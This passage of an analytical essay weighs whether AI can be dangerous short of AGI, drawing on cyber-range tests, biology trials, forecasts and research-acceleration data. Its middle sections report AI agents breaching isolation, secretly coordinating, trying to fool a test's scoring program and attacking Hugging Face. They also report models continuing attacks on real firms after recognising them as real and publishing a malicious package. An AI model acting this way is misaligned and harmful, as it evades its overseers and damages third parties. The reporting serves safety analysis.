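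The replacement of human labour across the board would be a clear case. Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks, and a company can do without a worker only if AI can do all 20. If AI can do a share $s$ of tasks and its gaps fall at random, it can do a share $s^{20}$ of whole jobs:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Share of jobs it can do completely |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
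| 100% | 100% |

Most jobs remain until AI is very broad, and then they disappear quickly. The losses would be more gradual if the tasks AI couldn't do were concentrated in a few occupations, such as nursing and plumbing, because AI could take over the other jobs earlier. Either way, breadth matters even if AI gains no new dangerous skill. Workers have influence because they can strike, and soldiers because they can refuse orders, but both lose that influence when no one needs them. A government that tested AI only for virology, hacking and AI research could miss this loss.

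*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says AGI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution or more. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which more than half the respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents mostly study AI rather than economic growth, so their forecast can't refute the argument about diffusion. But the paper also warns that states could be quick to attack in a crisis if they feared, even wrongly, that AI would let a rival destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike. Governments' beliefs about AGI could therefore make it dangerous even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about its effects.

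Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI would be "unquestionably impactful" if it outperformed people at most economically valuable work. They object that this describes the state of the world, which nobody can establish by testing a model before its release. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* adds that Narayanan himself foresees AI that chief executives could leave to make most big decisions, and that such a system would be close to AGI. The reply based on labour therefore counts against any suggestion that AGI is an empty idea, but it doesn't resolve their doubts about timing and warning.

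It also answers LeCun's complaint that human abilities aren't truly general, since an AI could replace human workers without being able to do anything they can't. It shows that Chen and colleagues set a lower bar for AGI, because the models they describe haven't replaced most workers. It doesn't answer Bengio or *Defining dangerous AI*, because an AI that helps someone attack a hospital is dangerous even if AI hasn't replaced the hospital's workers.

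## What systems not accepted as AGI have already done

During 2026, AI models took over simulated company networks in government tests, and some broke into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. All of them were general-purpose language models. Whether these cases show that AI can be dangerous without being AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If Chen and colleagues are right that today's language models already qualify, the cases show only that AGI can be dangerous. Under stricter definitions, such as one that scores models on ten abilities and gives GPT-5 57 out of 100, the models involved probably fall short of AGI, although newer models would presumably score higher than GPT-5.

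### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an attacker has to combine several different abilities across these steps.

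Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported six successes in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed to finish that attack.

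Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models. If two models were equally good, there would still be a 37% chance of a gap at least as wide as three successes against six, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. But a model doesn't have to succeed every time to be useful to an attacker. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time.

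An attacker might not get five attempts against a company with a security team, because a failed attempt could reveal the intrusion. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access.

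AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a harder range, a better-protected network in which the designers had planted no route for an attacker to find. The models had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
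| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The result still surprised AISI, which had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

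The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but provides much less evidence about whether they could get in. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same help.

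Other features of the test probably make the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

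These results support Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on one of their three dangerous abilities. Models whose status as AGI is still disputed seem to be gaining the ability to carry out highly sophisticated cyberattacks. But a small company network is a much lesser target than a country's power grid, and nobody was defending this one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

AISI had told its models to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person telling them to. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

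OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and almost all the tasks the agents later discussed were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They got past the barriers between them and set up a shared message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

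The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they searched Hugging Face's systems mainly for clues about how to fool the scoring program. Within hours they had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the program to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's program made no such check, so the attack did not help them cheat.

This is a good example of Bostrom's instrumental convergence. The agents' original goal was only to pass a test, but it led them to acquire credentials, computing resources and control over other people's machines. Some kept collecting these things for the group after they had stopped reasoning about their own tasks. People who think only general intelligence is dangerous often base their case on this kind of behaviour, but here it appeared in models few of them would call AGI.

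The agents did limited damage. OpenAI says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some of the agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company found no evidence that the intruders had altered the models and data it hosts for the public, and that it confirmed its own software packages were clean. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or its products.

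Luck may have helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably stopped them. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, then replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

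Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI now says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both claims are encouraging, but OpenAI made these checks after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

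Whether this counts as loss of control is debatable. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and for days OpenAI didn't know it needed to stop them. Its security team closed one route on 5 July and later wiped a message board, but by 8 July agents had set up another. However, when Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents reported the problem or waited. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried hard to deceive the scoring program. Carlsmith worries about systems that seek to gain and keep power over people, and the evidence for that here is weak.

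### Copies of one model

The attack is a poor example of patchwork AGI, even though hundreds of agents cooperated in it without a person in charge. A patchwork depends on agents with different skills, but nearly all of these agents had the same training and had begun with the same kind of task. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% were copies of one internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

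The agents still divided up the work. Some looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, some searched for credentials and others coordinated. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nobody had built the agents as specialists. They chose or accepted these roles during the attack, so a coordinator could presumably have swapped jobs with the agent it was directing.

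Cooperation still seems to have helped. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time to work. One reason is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, and the others could use what they learned. A lone agent might have lost its only run this way. The agents had also explored different places, so they had different evidence to share.

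The group also had far more computing power than any one agent. Nobody tested a single agent with the combined computing budget of all 700, so it is unclear how much of the success came from cooperation and how much from the extra computing power. Some agents also failed to cooperate, blocking others' work and ignoring requests to pause.

Agents also influenced one another's judgement. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part, but of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined in. A developer who tested one copy of the model alone would have missed this pressure. The attack is therefore much better evidence than the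 financial report for Miehling and colleagues' view that developers underestimate risks when they test models in isolation.

Wijk and colleagues say the analysis of the transcripts contained errors and may have made the attacking agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

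### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were trying to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

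| Model | Damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data | The model recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason. Anthropic found the breach in its later review. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to reach more of its infrastructure | The public registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. |
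| Internal research model | Broke into one company's internet-facing application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself. |

The earliest breaches dated from April, and the organisations themselves stopped none of these attacks. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is rare, but a developer that ran agents a million times would still see dozens of breaches at that rate. The figure also comes from tests in which the models had been told to attack something, so it isn't a good estimate of how often an agent doing office work would commit a breach.

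Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had reason to think that everything around them was part of an exercise. That description fits the third case well but Opus 4.7 less well. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the company was real, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. Anthropic hopes that the newest model's decision to stop is a sign of progress, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

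The models used basic techniques and exploited poor security, such as weak passwords. The harm came more from the access people had accidentally given the models, and from the models being wrong about where they were, than from exceptional ability. The danger is similar when someone connects a limited program to a weapon.

AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

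OpenAI and Anthropic had both run their models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, so their incidents are better evidence of what the models can do than of what the public versions would do. They also show that a dangerous model can cause harm before release, while its developer is still finding out how dangerous it is.

### A laboratory trial with novices

All these attacks took place on computers, where a model can do every step itself. Making a biological virus also takes laboratory skill and equipment. The largest public trial of whether chatbots give novices that skill found no clear benefit on its main measure.

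*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading chatbots with their safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

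To succeed on the main measure, participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus used as a stand-in. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did all three. If chatbots had turned amateurs into competent virologists, the difference between the groups would have been obvious.

The trial can't rule out a smaller benefit. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

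There were some signs that chatbots helped:

| Measure | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

People with chatbots also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

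The chatbots were least useful for choosing DNA sequences and reagents, where a beginner most needed expert advice. They often suggested the wrong ones, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

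Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their concern about virology partly on AI's scores in written tests, and this trial suggests that such scores overstate how much a model helps a beginner. But the trial used models that are now old. Participants began with several, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because newer biology systems make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI.

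The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants had a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't ask an expert for help. The trial did not test trained teams that lack one kind of expertise, which may be the groups that AI would help most.

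### How much breadth the attacks needed

None of these cases shows that specialised AI is enough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its hacking tasks as a "narrow cyber suite", but the models that attempted them can also write essays and analyse contracts. Direct evidence about specialised systems still comes from experiments like those with MegaSyn and the redesigned proteins, which stopped at the design stage.

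The models' general abilities, including language, planning and practical knowledge, probably helped in the real attacks. Mythos 5 had to open an account to publish its package. It tried several ways to meet the registration requirements, including trying to raise money, and failed each time before it found another route. A program that knew only how to break into software might have failed to register at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face read a research paper about their test, argued over tactics and delegated work.

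It is harder to tell how much of that breadth was necessary. Someone could train a model mainly on programming and computer networks, then compare it with a general one on AISI's ranges. If the specialist did equally well, the rest of the general model's knowledge would seem to matter little for cyberattack. A real attack on an organisation would test the specialist harder, because it might have to deceive an employee or understand an unfamiliar business. The general model would have less of an advantage if the human attacker could do those things.

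None of the cases described here was a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* reports a related argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but its release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is good evidence that releasing such a model doesn't automatically lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence that the model's cyber ability is harmless, because developers restrict what customers can do with their models, and people who want to cause a catastrophe may be rare or slow to organise. The Jakarta Post also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but gives no details of the damage.

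One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". That seems reasonable, because the agents were looking for clues about a test but had reached systems from which they could have done much more harm. People with the same access who wanted to harm Hugging Face's customers might have tried to tamper with the models and software those customers download. They would have needed more time before anyone locked them out, but it isn't obvious that they would have needed a more general AI.

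## How close AGI and dangerous capabilities are judged to be

AI models can already break into real companies, so planners need to know how soon more dangerous abilities might follow, and whether AGI will come before, after or alongside them. Published AGI forecasts differ by decades, but some of them are forecasts of different things.

### Forecasts and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, runs two questions on general AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published new dates in November 2026, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update*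 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains them. The table also includes Demis Hassabis's forecast from February 2026.

| Forecasters | Date asked | What has to exist | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Median 2050 |
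| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | October 2026 | One system that passes a set of easier tests, none involving robots | None | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and robotics | None | Median November 2030 |
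| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tasks | 2023 | Unaided machines that outperform people at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2047 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, occupations | 2023 | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2116 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
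| Hassabis | February 2026 | AGI, with no specific test | None stated | 2031–2034 |

The wording of a question can by itself change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines could do every occupation, and the answers were 69 years apart. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the gap probably reflects how the researchers interpreted the question more than what they knew about AI.

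On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI is about three years later under the harder definition. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, explains that in the Turing test judges question the system through text, images and audio and try to make it fail. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that this definition could exclude a system that does most office jobs, because robotics lags behind other abilities. It could also include a system that can't do most remote jobs, because the tests don't require long projects or new scientific ideas.

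Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and the median of 357 forecasters is 28 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the "first general AI system". This calculation is rough because different people answered the two questions and medians don't add up exactly. Even so, it shows how a strict definition that requires robotic abilities could date AGI after superintelligence only because robots were slow to improve.

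The largest disagreement in the table is mostly about how fast AI will improve, not how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AGI to match a 90th-percentile professional, a lower bar than Lifland and colleagues' top expert, yet its panel expects AGI more than 20 years later. The cost limit and the need for the panel to agree might account for a few of those years.

The panel's forecast is also later than its 2050 date suggests. That date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. In that case, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%, so the overall chance is roughly 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

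Forecasts can also go out of date within months. In June 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, and by October it had moved about ten months earlier. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, which might make its dates too early. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost all of them had underestimated it. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. That favours the earlier dates in the table, but accuracy over 18 months is only weak evidence that a forecast for 2050 will be right.

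### What time horizons measure

The best-known chart of AI progress shows METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt well-defined tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

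$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

For Claude Mythos Preview, $h$ was at least 16 hours, but the 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If $h$ was exactly 16 hours, the same curve implies that the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the results. The four-minute figure is therefore very rough, but it shows that a model with a 16-hour horizon is dependable only on much shorter tasks.

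METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the strongest models often fail. It needs such tasks to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was still within the measurable range.

Near that limit, the results depend more on how METR analyses them. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had changed the set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Even large changes like these have a modest effect on forecasts. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress, and a 55% rise equals about eleven weeks.

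The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview came close, at 3.1 hours, before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon, at the same success rate, in 2030. That is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours, which would take under six months at the recent rate. For the eight-hour horizon to arrive in 2030, progress would have to slow to about one doubling every three years. Progress may well slow, but METR had seen no sign of that.

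A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR points out that the people it times are like new hires with no knowledge of the project, and that computers can mark its tasks. Most jobs depend on colleagues and on goals that are hard to score, and models do markedly worse when people judge their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap has been growing.

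*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The two judgements are compatible, since a model can do some things remarkably well and still fall short of the standard for an employee.

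*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer.

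Training that relies on quick feedback improves cyberattack skills quickly, because a hacker finds out almost at once whether a break-in has worked. But someone planning to seize power may wait months to learn whether an alliance or a deception was wise. Such training could therefore produce AI systems that are expert hackers well before it produces good strategists or AGI.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

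GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, and 99.9% on the same day with its earlier reasoning available. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran the model with two harnesses, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. The lower score came from the harness used for every company's model, which did not keep earlier reasoning, and the higher score came from one that used OpenAI's own features to keep it.

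ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair way to compare companies' models. The higher score is more informative for judging danger, because an attacker would use whatever software worked best. The 37-point gap also shows how quickly an apparent weakness can disappear, since closing it didn't require training a new model.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. That was sensible, because working out the rules of a small game is only one part of general intelligence. The games don't involve month-long projects, difficult colleagues or most of the knowledge that professionals use.

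### How fast cyber abilities are growing

AISI's May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that the newest models had exceeded the earlier trend on hacking tasks. AISI also estimated that METR's 80% time horizon, which covers software work more broadly, was doubling every 4.2 months.

At that rate, a horizon grows about sevenfold in a year and about fiftyfold in two. If the horizon for hacking grew as fast, a water company that took two years to replace an old control system would finish when AI could complete hacking tasks about fifty times as long as when it started. But a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful, and AISI's tests have mostly lacked human defenders.

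Progress on a particular target can also be more abrupt than a doubling time suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed.

A single discovery could matter more than any trend. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, American security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The agencies' statement concerned recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, but the details were still unclear. An AI system that found a practical way to break the encryption protecting banks and websites would be enormously dangerous, even if it were useless at almost everything else.

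### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most striking figures AI companies publish about their own research are often the least reliable. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and how it framed them. People are also poor at judging how long their work would have taken without AI.

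METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better method. METR randomly assigned researchers to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make the same training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot used one task and compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

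METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the pace of AI progress across a whole company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

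| Way of estimating the change | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

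Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that public models show a jump at Claude Mythos but otherwise fit a steady trend, and that the acceleration stands out once unreleased models are included.

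In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with a doubled pace. Suppose each unit of progress that people lead makes AI good enough to add a further $r$ units, each of which again adds $r$. If $r$ is below one, the total is:

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which in this toy model means an $r$ of about 0.41. With $r$ below one, progress would soon die away if people stopped contributing, like an outbreak in which each patient infects fewer than one other person. Once $r$ reached one, progress could continue without human contributions. METR's results fit an $r$ below one, because human researchers still direct the work. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important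 contributions to model training on its own.

People disagree about how soon that will change. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May, which would put $r$ at about 0.17 then. If $r$ kept rising at the same pace, it would reach one around the start of 2028. Two points are very weak evidence of a trend, and using METR's 1.4 instead of 1.9 would put the current $r$ at only about 0.24. The example mainly shows why people who accept similar figures can still disagree about whether a runaway process is near.

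Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Several of their methods point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about it. Their own model had also given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. They were right to change their minds, but such a bad failure makes the model an unreliable basis for a new date.

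Others who take the report seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against expecting superintelligence that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company had already crossed it. Neither claim depends on whether Anthropic's models are AGI.

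### If the dangers come years before AGI, or at the same time

If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about AGI and cyber abilities keep growing at something like their recent pace, people would live for two decades or more with AI that could attack well-defended networks but couldn't replace most professionals. Misuse would be the main concern at first, because criminals and governments could supply whatever the models lacked. Attacks would do damage, but defenders would learn from each one, and workers and soldiers would keep their influence because they would still be needed. An AGI forecast would be little help in deciding when to protect a hospital from cyberattacks.

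If Lifland and colleagues are right, expert hacking, automated AI research and AI that can do all white-collar work could arrive within a year or two of one another. Whether danger requires AGI would then matter little in practice, because people would have about as long to prepare for one as for the other. Forecasts of AGI would help predict when the danger will come, but its arrival would provide hardly any warning. People might have to deal with misuse, loss of control and the replacement of human workers at once, without having learned much from smaller disasters.

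Faster progress would also make testing harder. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. If AI sped up progress tenfold, a horizon that now doubles every four months would double every 12 days, so a company might have a much better model before METR had finished measuring the last one.

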